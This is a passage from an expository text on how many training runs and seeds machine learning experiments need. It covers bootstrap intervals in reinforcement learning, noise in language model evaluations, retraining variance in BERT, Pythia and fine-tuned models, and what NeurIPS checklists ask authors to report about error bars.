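Intervals for a single task need more runs than intervals that pool several tasks, because they can't use data from the other tasks. On Atari 100k, bootstrap intervals for individual games needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 were too few. In *CRAX* (2026), which introduces a set of fast simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval for a single task was on average about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. The paper describes the benefit of further seeds as small on most tasks, but ±22% is still larger than many claimed improvements.

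The stratified bootstrap treats the tasks as fixed, so its interval shows how the result might change with new runs on the same games. Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games to estimate how the result might change with a different selection. This made the intervals much wider.

What to resample depends on what the researcher wants to generalize to. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) evaluate AI agents that operate phone apps. Their benchmark has several scenarios for each app, and each scenario can start with different data and screen designs. They resample the scenarios, starting conditions and repeated attempts, but keep the apps fixed because they chose them deliberately. Intervals that treated all attempts as independent missed the true value more than half the time on realistic benchmark structures.

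### Published improvements on other benchmarks

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published results on three other benchmarks. On the full Atari benchmark, M-IQN had a higher reported median than Rainbow, an older method, but their intervals overlapped heavily. The intervals for C51 and a version of DQN with a newer optimizer also overlapped heavily, although researchers considered C51 much better than DQN.

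The second benchmark was six robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Eight of the nine algorithms compared had been reported to improve on at least one of the others. Most did not consistently rank above the algorithms they had reportedly improved on, and most of the intervals overlapped. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious.

Overlapping intervals are weak evidence for that conclusion. If two methods have equal standard errors and their 95% intervals just touch, the gap between them is about 2.8 times its own standard error, which gives p = 0.006. So two intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference is statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference in such cases. The overlaps show that the original papers had not established their improvements, but some may still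 be real.

On Procgen, a set of 16 games that test whether agents can generalize, "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" used ten runs per game to estimate the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen game. For several published claims of improvement, this probability was only 50% to 70%. UCB-DrAC, which had been reported as an improvement on PLR, had a 40% to 50% chance of beating it.

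A probability of improvement of 60% means that one run of the new method beats one run of the old one 60% of the time on a randomly chosen task, not that there is a 60% chance that the new method is better. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, 60% corresponds to a true advantage of 0.36 standard deviations, and 70% to 0.74. An accurately measured 60% is therefore a small but real improvement, but if the interval around the estimate includes 50%, there may be no improvement.

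### Why another study called for hundreds of runs

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, were much more pessimistic. They argue that bootstrap intervals are unreliable with fewer than 100 runs per task, and that finding the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands. (The first author is Scott Jordan, not the Jordan who trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks.)

They tested eight algorithms on 14 small, classic problems, such as balancing a pole and finding a way through a grid. Because these problems run quickly, the researchers could train each algorithm about 334,000 times on each one and treat the results as the true values. They then drew 1,000 sets of runs at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per problem. For each set, they calculated an interval for every algorithm's overall score and checked whether all eight intervals contained the corresponding true scores.

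When every problem had equal weight and there were few runs, at least one interval missed the true value too often. The paper's text gives the minimum for reliable intervals as 100 runs per problem, but one chart caption gives 50. The paper also tests weights chosen through a mathematical game, so that no algorithm can come first merely because the weights suit it. Those intervals were reliable from about ten runs but too wide to separate the algorithms. Even with 100 runs, their average width was 0.18 on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1.

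Agarwal and colleagues had found good coverage with about ten runs, but they checked one interval at a time, whereas Jordan and colleagues needed all eight to be right at once. This stricter criterion can't explain the failures by itself. Eight independent 95% intervals would all be right only 66% of the time, but Jordan and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the 5% error rate by 112, the number of combinations of algorithm and problem. For scores that follow a bell curve, this makes each interval about 1.8 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval.

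The normalization is a more likely cause. Jordan and colleagues used a ratio:

normalized score = (score − lowest possible score) / (baseline's average score − lowest possible score)

The baseline is another algorithm in the comparison, and each algorithm takes this role in turn. Its average is also uncertain because it must be estimated from the same few runs. Suppose the baseline's true average is 0.1 above the lowest possible score, but small sets of runs give 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half. A method also 0.1 above the lowest score should get a ratio of 1, but it gets 2 or 0.67, which average 1.33. Error in the baseline's average therefore shifts the whole interval as well as adding noise. By contrast, the human and random scores used for Atari by Agarwal and colleagues are the same in every experiment. Agarwal and colleagues had seen a related problem on Procgen, where dividing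 by PPO's scores gave a few games too much influence, and they recommended fixed minimum and maximum scores instead.

Jordan and colleagues used the mean as their summary score because they wanted bad runs to count, while Agarwal and colleagues tested coverage for the IQM as well. Rare failures can change a mean considerably. On the navigation task where about 5% of DQN runs went badly wrong, Patterson and colleagues needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals around the mean.

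Finally, Agarwal and colleagues checked coverage for only one algorithm, and they estimated the true value from 200 runs. A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of being absent from 200, so their check would probably have missed its effect. Neither study varied these differences one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The results support intervals computed from about ten runs for an IQM on a large suite with fixed normalization. They give much less support to intervals for a mean when the normalization depends on the runs.

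The claim about hundreds or thousands of runs concerns a different problem, identifying the best algorithm. Even perfect intervals will overlap when the leading algorithms are nearly equal, as the power formula implies. The number of runs needed also depends on the rule for declaring a winner. Jordan and colleagues counted an algorithm as a possible winner if its interval overlapped the leader's. With their very wide intervals, this rule requires about three times as many runs as testing the leader's advantage over each of the other seven algorithms with a Bonferroni correction. A more efficient test would lower their numbers, but separating nearly equal algorithms would still take far more than ten runs.

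### Choosing questions that a few runs can answer

Because of these costs, Jordan and colleagues recommend weaker claims about rankings and more experiments on how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. Of 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, 131 compared methods on benchmarks and 51 included a scientific test.

In one example, researchers compared ways of exploring a small grid of four rooms, with 100 runs of each. Some agents received extra reward for trying unfamiliar actions, and others began episodes in places they had rarely visited. The new starting places improved the agents' decisions over more of the grid, which a comparison of final scores would not have shown. Such tests don't always need fewer runs, but researchers can choose questions and environments that fit their budget.

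Patterson and colleagues give similar advice. They compare a researcher who can't do enough runs to an animal laboratory that can afford only one rat and would have to study something else. Large numbers of runs are practical in small environments. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) used 350 seeds per condition in tasks small enough for the agent to store its estimates in a table. But a result from a small grid may not carry over to agents with large neural networks.

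### Showing how much individual runs vary

Someone who plans to train a single agent needs to know how widely individual runs vary, which a confidence interval for the mean doesn't show. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN 1,000 times on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The average return was about −425, but the most common result was around −450, and a smaller group of runs scored around −250.

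They recommend tolerance intervals for this purpose. A tolerance interval contains a chosen share of all future runs, such as 90%, with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. To build one, a researcher sorts the observed runs, finds the values that enclose the middle 90%, and moves these limits outwards to allow for the small sample. Like a standard deviation, the interval doesn't shrink to zero as the number of runs grows.

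This method works for any distribution of scores, but it needs at least 46 runs to give an interval that contains 90% of future runs with 95% confidence. With 46 runs, that interval stretches from the worst run to the best. The range of only five runs has about an 8% chance of containing 90% of future runs.

Patterson and colleagues advise against error bars of one standard error, because these give a low confidence level that researchers never chose. They suggest choosing a confidence level first and drawing the matching interval.

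They also reran a well-known comparison on HalfCheetah, in which the algorithm SAC had beaten DDPG. The original paper used five runs and shaded the area between the worst and best. With 30 runs, SAC's average was lower than the published one and the shaded area was wider. The average matched once they started training with a period of random actions, which appeared in the code but not in the paper. The shaded area matched more closely only when they picked the best five of the 30 seeds.

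This doesn't show that the original researchers selected their seeds, because the range from worst to best tends to widen with more runs. If results are normally distributed, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 4.1 with 30. The stronger finding is that the DDPG baseline, with better settings, was competitive with SAC and probably better when neither algorithm used the initial random actions.

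### Confidence intervals or significance tests

Henderson et al. and Colas et al. recommended significance tests for comparing two methods on one task. Agarwal et al. reject these tests because they reduce the evidence to "significant" or "not significant", and readers often misunderstand both labels. For example, SPR's lead over DER was not significant with five to 15 runs but was significant with more.

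An interval for the difference is more informative than a significance test. With five runs, the 95% interval put the median of one version of DrQ between 0.01 and 0.21 above DER's. A test would show only that the difference is significant, while the interval shows that it could be negligible or large. Patterson and colleagues also prefer intervals for this reason.

They add that the p-value is not the probability that a finding is wrong, and cite simulations suggesting that the true error rate for a result with p = 0.05 may be as high as 26%. The rate depends on how many of the tested ideas work. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new methods really differ from their baselines and that experiments have 80% power. Tests at the 5% level would find 80 real differences and 45 false ones, so 36% of the significant results would be false. With five runs per method and a true difference of one standard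 deviation, Welch's test has only 27% power. It would find 27 real differences and the same 45 false ones, so most of the significant results would be false.

But intervals have the same problem. A 95% t-interval for a difference excludes zero exactly when the corresponding two-sided t-test gives a p-value below 0.05, so researchers who announce an improvement whenever the interval excludes zero will make as many false claims as those who use the test. Agarwal and colleagues use a similar rule in their appendix, calling an improvement statistically significant if the interval for its probability lies above 50%. Henderson and colleagues recommended confidence intervals as well as tests. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how to present the evidence.

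Intervals need the same corrections as tests when there are many comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length guide, recommends bootstrap intervals with a Bonferroni correction. Researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those they declare significant.

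## Language models, where repeated training is expensive

A language model goes through at least two stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict words in a very large collection of text. In fine-tuning, which is part of post-training, it learns from a smaller set of examples or by reinforcement learning. Pretraining a large model costs so much that papers usually describe one pretrained model, and many describe only one fine-tuned model per method.

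Papers that train a language model only once may still report several seeds and an error bar. The seeds often control how the trained model samples its answers, and the error bar often covers only the variation due to the choice of test questions.

### Three kinds of noise

A trained language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely words. The same model can therefore solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Together with retraining and the choice of questions, this gives three sources of noise:

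| Source of noise | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The seed of the training run | Would this training method produce an equally good model again? |
| Sampling | The random choice of words in the answers | Would this model get the same score on the same test again? |
| Test items | The questions | Would this model get the same score on other questions of the same kind? |

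*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates sampling noise from test-item noise with a standard result in probability. Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and the average of these probabilities is p. The variance of one answer to a randomly chosen question is then

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The first term on the right is sampling noise and the second is test-item noise. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the model has a 90% chance on half of them and a 10% chance on the other half. Sampling noise alone gives its score a standard deviation of 3 points, test-item noise alone gives 4, and the two together give 5. If the model answers every question 64 times, sampling noise falls to about 0.4 points, but test-item noise stays at 4.

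Testing two models on the same questions cancels part of the test-item noise, as sharing data splits does. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that these paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can, especially when sampling noise is larger than test-item noise.

Repeated answers don't reduce retraining noise at all, because they all come from the same weights. On a fixed test,

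variance of the average score = T/R + S/(R × K)

where T is the variance from retraining, S is the variance from sampling, R is the number of trained models and K is the number of times each model takes the test. Suppose retraining has a standard deviation of 4 points and sampling has one of 3. With one model and 64 attempts, the average still has a standard deviation of 4.0 points. With four models and 16 attempts each, which is the same number of answers, it is 2.0.

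The usual formula for how many training runs are needed requires the spread in results between runs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, lists three figures that researchers might wrongly use instead: the variation between saved versions of the model within one run, the uncertainty from a finite test set, and the variation between prompts.

### Models pretrained many times

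A few groups have pretrained smaller models repeatedly to measure retraining noise. For example, Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs in 2022, the 25 separately pretrained versions of BERT from the earlier example of pairing runs by seed. Knopov and Shvai analysed the models' accuracy after fine-tuning on three tasks. RTE and MNLI involve predicting whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 involves predicting whether a film review is positive.

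| Task | Test questions | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 25 models | Test-item noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 62.8% | 6.1 points | 2.9 points |
| SST-2 | 872 | 92.0% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 84.3% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

The spread on RTE is almost 30 times the spread on MNLI, even though the pretrained models and the fine-tuning recipe are the same. A single figure therefore cannot describe BERT's seed variation across tasks.

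On SST-2 and MNLI, the models differ from one another by less than the test-item noise because they agree on most questions. All 25 models correctly classified the same 82% of the SST-2 reviews, and those reviews add nothing to the spread between models. Someone who wants to compare two methods on this test should plan with the spread between models alone. Showing that the methods are equivalent within one point would then take five runs per method, rather than the 20 needed if the test-item noise were added. But the result would apply only to the 872 reviews in the test.

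Knopov and Shvai also used a larger set of 125 runs, varying both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. The pretraining seed accounted for about 38% of the variance on SST-2 and MNLI and 13% on RTE. The rest came from fine-tuning, so repeating only that stage, which takes less compute, captures most of the variation. It misses the rest because every fine-tuned model shares the same pretrained weights. Even an unlimited number of fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model is worth only about 2.6 fully independent runs when the pretraining share is 38%, and about eight when it is 13%. This limitation matters for claims about pretraining, but much less for choosing how to fine-tune one particular model.

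Unlike BERT, which classifies text, most current language models generate it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pretraining of five sizes of the generative Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million weights, adding nine new runs to the existing one for each size. The new seeds changed the initial weights and how the software mixed documents into training batches. The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about science, everyday reasoning and language.

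Average accuracy was similar across seeds in all but two of the 50 runs. Both exceptions were 410-million-weight models whose training error had jumped suddenly. None of the 40 smaller models had such jumps or counted as an outlier. Two failures in the ten runs at the largest size are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that a larger model can fail in ways that its smaller versions don't.

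Models with similar accuracy also gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On two science tests, kappa between models trained with different seeds was about 0.5 at the end of training. Even if the average score is stable, a claim about particular answers may not hold for a retrained model.

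Repeated training of larger models is rare. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten Llama-2 models with seven billion weights each, which another group trained in 2024 but did not release. Because of the cost, van der Wal and colleagues limited their own collection to models with at most 410 million weights.

### Mathematics tests with 30 questions

Measuring sampling noise takes much less compute than repeating training, since it only requires running the finished model again. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) measured it for nine models that work through a problem in writing before answering. Two of the tests were small sets of competition problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points on AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and by 2.5 on AMC'23, which has 40.

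The researchers ran each model 20 times on each test, changing only the seed that controls the choice of words. Scores varied by up to 15 points on one of the two small tests and 13 on the other. The paper's text describes standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but 15 can't be right, because the standard deviation of a model's score on 30 independently answered questions can't exceed about 9 points. The standard deviations in the paper's main results don't exceed 9.0. The larger figures in the text probably describe the range between runs.

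To see how many runs are enough, the team averaged one to ten runs on AIME'24 and checked how much the averages varied. The averages varied greatly with one run, were still unstable with two and were much steadier with ten. The team therefore recommends doing at least ten evaluation runs on small tests and reporting the mean and standard deviation. The standard error keeps falling beyond ten runs. For a model with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, it is 3.4 points after two runs, 1.5 after ten and 0.6 after 64.

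Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models under the same conditions. Many of them started from R1-Distill, a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of a larger one. Other groups had trained it further with reinforcement learning and reported improvements. These are the average scores over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 |
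|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting point) | 28.7 (4.8) | 22.3 (5.2) | 71.5 (3.9) |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 (6.0) | 21.3 (4.2) | 75.0 (3.3) |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 (7.7) | 22.7 (5.6) | 73.0 (5.7) |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 (4.6) | 24.7 (6.5) | 69.2 (5.5) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 (5.5) | 24.0 (6.4) | 72.5 (5.4) |
| II-Thought | 32.0 (5.9) | 24.0 (4.1) | 79.5 (5.1) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 (4.3) | 27.0 (3.7) | 78.8 (4.1) |
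| DeepScaleR | 37.0 (6.6) | 30.3 (4.3) | 76.2 (4.6) |

The Open-RS models' reported gains of 10 to 15 points almost disappeared. STILL-3 kept a lead of 6.0 points on AIME'24, about 2.6 times the standard error, but led by less than two points on the other two tests. The team credits only DeepScaleR with robust gains, but FastCuRL's gains seem robust too. It led the starting model by 7.6, 4.7 and 7.3 points on the three tests, each more than twice its standard error.

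Larger gains from other kinds of training remained. OpenThinker, which was trained on worked solutions, scored 30.5 on AIME'24 and 26.0 on AIME'25, compared with 12.3 and 7.3 for the model it started from.

Sampling noise is only one possible reason the other gains shrank. The original papers used different temperatures, prompts, length limits and software. Changing the temperature alone moved scores by up to 15 points. Running one Open-RS model on five computer clusters gave averages up to 8 points apart, though sampling noise alone would produce a gap of about 4 points.

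Averaging ten runs on AIME'24 also leaves the noise from the choice of questions unchanged. R1-Distill's average of 28.7% implies a standard deviation of about 8.3 points for a single run on 30 random questions of this kind. Sampling from the model accounts for 4.8 points, which leaves about 6.7 for the questions, since variances add and standard deviations don't. Several models gained much less on AIME'25 than on AIME'24, which Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Each test has only 30 problems, so some of that difference could be due to the choice of problems.

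Each row of the table reports one trained model. The results are good evidence that the released DeepScaleR model beats its starting point on these tests, but they can't show how often its training method would produce a model that good.

### Retraining a fine-tuned model

Dodge and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2020, when they fine-tuned BERT many times with different seeds and got substantially different results. Two works from 2026 estimate the spread across seeds for newer models.

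Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-weight Qwen model to reason in Greek by training a small set of added weights. They spent several weeks comparing training data and recipes before repeating one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The model always chose the most probable next word, so sampling noise did not cause the differences.

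The range of 7.7 points was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured from single runs, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The standard deviation was 4.4 points. They call retraining noise roughly twice the test-item noise, which they put at ±3.4 points, but they don't explain which two figures they compare. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the corresponding standard deviation is about 1.7 points, and retraining noise is about 2.5 times as large. With only three runs, the estimate is rough, and the 95% interval for the retraining standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

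The low score came from one bad run, which scored about 20 points below the others on logic and left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. This looks more like the occasional failed runs in reinforcement learning than like normally distributed variation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three ends this way, but one failure in three runs is compatible with almost any failure rate.

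They also compared carefully selected training examples with the same number of random ones. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, and they concluded that data selection has no effect. But their own estimate of the standard deviation was 4.4 points, which is too large to support that conclusion. It gives the gap between two single runs a standard error of 6.2, so the true difference could be ten points in either direction.

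Other results were much more stable. All three runs reasoned in Greek, which the original model had done on none of 1,000 questions. Their typical reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. A 6.9-point accuracy difference between two kinds of recipe also held up, because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

Verma's handbook similarly estimates a standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs when fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs. With that much variation, the usual power calculation gives 16 runs per method to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 100 for a 2-point gain. According to one caption in the handbook, a 5-point gain is defensible after three runs, but the required number in the table beside it is 16.

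These numbers depend on the assumed spread, as the same calculation for the other models shows:

| Fine-tuned models | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method to detect a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on MNLI | 0.2 points | 2 |
| BERT on SST-2 | 0.5 points | 3 |
| Qwen on the Greek test | 4.4 points | about 76 |
| Verma's reinforcement learning runs | 5 points | about 100 |
| BERT on RTE | 6.1 points | about 146 |

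"A hundred seeds for two points" is therefore not a general rule for language models. The Greek figure is especially uncertain, because the ends of its interval correspond to about 20 and 3,000 runs.

Reducing the spread can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version of the model with 4-bit weights had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut the required number of runs from 56 to about seven. Verma had also claimed, based on one seed, that the 4-bit version was as accurate as the normal one, but later retracted that claim because it did not hold up.

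### Claims about what happens inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained model produces its output. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Nobody knows the model's true features, so researchers use indirect quality metrics to compare autoencoders.

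Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four similar variants of an autoencoder with three seeds each, and scored them at ten points during training. Only seven of 34 metrics clearly distinguished differences between the variants from variation across seeds and fluctuations during training. Four of the seven measure how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity. On nine metrics, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds.

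That is about what chance would produce. If four variants are equally good, three seeds will produce three different winners 37.5% of the time, or on about ten of the 27 metrics that didn't separate them. The result shows that someone who trained each variant once would have reported a winner on every metric, mostly by luck. It doesn't prove that the metrics are useless, because the variants may be almost equally good.

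Chanin also scored one fixed autoencoder five times with different evaluation seeds. One metric, which uses a language model to describe the features, varied by only 0.5% of its average, yet it was among those that couldn't separate the four variants. Repeating the measurement on one autoencoder would therefore not have revealed this problem.

In interpretability, a seed can also determine which parts of a network the researcher tests. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) studied attention heads, the components that let a language model use information from earlier words. Xu looked for the heads that help the model continue a repeated pattern by predicting "B" after "A" when "A B" has appeared earlier. Switching these heads off should destroy this ability, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers should not.

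Pythia 1B, a model with a billion weights, normally had an accuracy of 4.05% on this task. In one control, switching off a random selection of heads raised it to 36.05%. Xu repeated the control with eight other random selections, and accuracy averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. The 36.05% was a real measurement for those particular heads, but it didn't represent the effect of switching off random heads in general. Follow-up experiments found no consistent explanation for it. In two other models, the first random selection gave a typical result.

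Xu recommends at least five selections when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one adequate when the effect is small. But a researcher following this rule whose first selection in Pythia 1B happened to give 4% would have stopped there and missed the wide spread.

None of those controls involved retraining. In a separate experiment, Xu trained a 51-million-weight model six times, and each model learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text. The method identified partly different heads in each model. In one model, switching off four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, and switching off the heads identified in a second model had almost no effect. But switching off the first model's four heads in the second model also cut its accuracy, from 53% to 25%. A claim that particular heads perform a task may therefore be true of one trained model and only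 partly true of another.

### When one training run is enough

Single runs can be defended when the effect is large compared with the spread between runs, but a single run can't reveal that spread. In the Greek study, the change from never reasoning in Greek to nearly always doing so needs no significance test. A large gain in accuracy is less reliable evidence. For BERT on RTE, one learning rate was 9.8 points better than another on average over 25 pairs of runs. The difference had a standard deviation of about 7 points across pairs, so a single pair would have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of favouring the worse learning rate.

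Large effects can also depend on how researchers test the model. Verma describes a fine-tuned model that scored 16.7 points higher than its starting model when both answered directly, but 23.6 points lower when both could reason first. Extra training seeds would not have revealed this reversal if researchers had tested every model only on direct answers.

Another defence applies to measurements of a fixed system. Verma reports a single-seed result for a technique that speeds up a language model by having a smaller program guess several words ahead. The number of guessed words that the main model accepts varied little between prompts, and by only 1.6 points across temperatures, so Verma puts the uncertainty at ±2 points. That is reasonable for this pair of programs. Verma also argues that this stability shows the variation between seeds must be small, but testing different prompts and temperatures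 doesn't measure how the result would change if someone retrained the guessing program.

Someone choosing between released models is also measuring fixed systems, so enough questions and repeated answers are sufficient without any retraining.

When a model is too expensive to train twice, the remaining option is to train smaller ones repeatedly and assume that the large model's results would vary by a similar amount. Van der Wal and colleagues found some support for this, since training followed similar stages at all five sizes and seeds rarely changed average accuracy much. But the only two outliers occurred at the largest size, 410 million weights, and the biggest current models are far larger. The small models must also be tested on the same task as the large one, because the MultiBERTs showed that the spread on one task can be 30 times the spread on another. Repeated runs of small models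 can therefore give reason to distrust a small claimed gain, but a narrow spread among them is weaker evidence that one run of a much larger model is enough.

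## What conferences ask authors to report

Most machine learning results first appear at a few large annual conferences, so the organisers can ask nearly every author in the field about seeds and error bars. NeurIPS, one of the largest, began doing this in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes its programme. Joelle Pineau had also worked on Henderson and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning.

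The programme had three parts: a policy that encouraged authors to release their code, a challenge in which other researchers tried to reproduce accepted papers, and a checklist. The organisers tried out an early version of the checklist on papers that NeurIPS had already accepted in 2018. In May 2019 they made a revised version compulsory for every submission. Authors answered yes, no or not applicable to each item and could add a comment. Four items concerned the reporting of results:

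- the exact number of evaluation runs
- a clear definition of the measure or statistics
- clearly defined error bars
- an average together with a measure of variation, such as the standard deviation

Version 2.0 of the *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* includes the number of "training and evaluation runs". The *Reproducibility Checklist* used in 2021 by NAACL, a language processing conference, has the same wording. "Evaluation runs" is ambiguous, because an author could count repeated tests of a single trained network.

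In 2019, authors said they had clearly defined their measures in 87% of submissions, but they marked error bars as not applicable for 36%. Theory papers made up only 9% of submissions, so they can't account for most of these. For 89% of submissions, authors said they had described how they ran their experiments, so at least 25% of all submissions had experiments but had error bars marked as not applicable.

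Some answers may also have been wrong. Authors said they had provided code for about 40% of submissions, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those. Some reviewers may have overlooked the code. Pineau and colleagues list the accuracy of authors' answers as an open question.

### One question about error bars

In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a broader checklist that also covered ethics and effects on society. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), wrote that they wanted to place minimal burden on authors. They built the checklist into the paper template so that reviewers would find the answers after the references.

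NeurIPS now asked authors only one question about statistics: whether they had reported error bars, for example "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". The example made retraining the obvious source of variation to report, but authors no longer had to state the number of runs.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, date the checklists at AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences, to 2021, and the one at ICML, a large machine learning conference, to 2023. However, Pineau and colleagues mention that ICML had already adapted their checklist in 2020. ICLR, which specialises in deep learning, has invited authors to add an optional reproducibility statement since 2022.

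Coakley and colleagues compare conferences' reporting rules on seven points, including code, data, hardware and software versions. IJCAI's checklist covers all seven, while ICLR's guideline covers only code and data. None of the points involves seeds or error bars. They help others repeat an experiment, but a paper can satisfy all seven without showing how much its results vary.

### The current NeurIPS question

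By 2025 NeurIPS had rewritten its question about error bars. In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS asks whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance. The question no longer mentions the random seed, but the instructions below it are much more detailed than in 2021.

Authors should answer "Yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support their main claims. "N/A" is only for papers without experiments, so the many authors who chose it in 2019 would now have to answer "Yes" or "No".

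Under the guidelines, authors should also state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the split between training and test data, the initial weights, or a complete rerun under the same conditions. This is perhaps the most useful instruction, because error bars from retraining and from the choice of test questions can look identical on a chart.

Authors are then instructed to explain how they calculated the error bars, such as by a formula or a bootstrap, and to state any assumptions, such as normally distributed errors. The label "95% confidence interval" isn't enough, because a bootstrap interval from a few runs can be much narrower than a t-interval. Authors must also say whether a bar shows the standard deviation or the standard error.

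NeurIPS accepts error bars of one standard deviation or standard error ("1-sigma") if authors label them. If authors haven't checked that the errors are normally distributed, it prefers that they report "2-sigma" bars rather than claim 96% confidence. That is sensible, but with few runs the claim can be wrong even when scores are normally distributed. A range of two standard errors on either side of the average then contains the true mean only 88% of the time with five runs, and 82% with three.

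Authors should avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. Pham and colleagues' LeNet5 runs averaged about 77% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points, so a symmetric bar of one standard deviation would reach about 116%.

### What authors can leave out

NeurIPS sets no minimum number of seeds, so an author can follow all these instructions with only three runs per method. It doesn't directly ask for the number of runs either, although the guidelines on limitations encourage authors to discuss whether they tested a method "with a few runs".

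Authors don't have to give an interval for the difference between two methods, even though that difference is usually the paper's main claim. Separate error bars for each method are a poor substitute. A significance test is one way to justify answering "Yes" on the checklist, but it is optional.

A researcher who trains each model only once can still answer "Yes" by calculating error bars from the test questions and explaining this in the paper.

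Under another question, about computing resources, authors should disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for instance because of preliminary or failed runs. This could reveal that unreported runs exist, but it wouldn't show whether the authors had picked the best of N seeds.

### Three published answers

In *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (January 2026) tested new methods for selecting which earlier words a language model uses. They answered "No" to the statistical question, explaining that they had run three seeds and reported averages without error bars, confidence intervals or tests.

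They could have reported the variation without more compute, either by calculating a rough standard deviation from the three scores for each method or by printing all three. In their answer, they also mention reporting each method's best results across the seeds, which leaves it unclear which figures are averages. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

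Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) also answered "No" for *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, although they had repeated each experiment ten times. They studied how a network's initial weights affect its resistance to deliberately altered inputs, and reported gaps of up to 50% between ways of choosing those weights. Gaps that large may well exceed the variation between seeds, but readers can't check this from averages alone.

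They explained that they mainly used figures, for which they considered the mean appropriate, but shaded bands around the curves could have shown the spread. They added that using each dataset's public split reduced the effect of randomness. Using a single split makes the runs more alike, but it also hides the uncertainty that comes from the choice of data.

Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) answered "Yes" in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*. They compared ten methods for predicting the time until an event, such as a death, on 49 datasets. They used five-fold cross-validation, training each method five times and testing it on a different fifth of the data each time. They also fitted a statistical model to all the results and reported Bayesian intervals, which are ranges that contain each effect with a stated probability under that model. They avoided significance tests because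 they were making many comparisons.

Because it varies the data, this approach may be more informative than three seeds on one split, although the five scores are not independent.

These examples can't show how common each kind of answer is, but they show that readers can infer little about the number of runs from a "Yes" or "No". Ennadir and colleagues answered "No" although they did ten runs, and an author with three runs and a standard-error bar could answer "Yes".

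### What reviewers do with a "No"

Authors may answer "no." Beygelzimer and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they expected this answer in some cases and that it was not a reason to reject a paper. The 2026 guidelines still accept it if authors justify it, and one good justification they list is that error bars would require too much computation.

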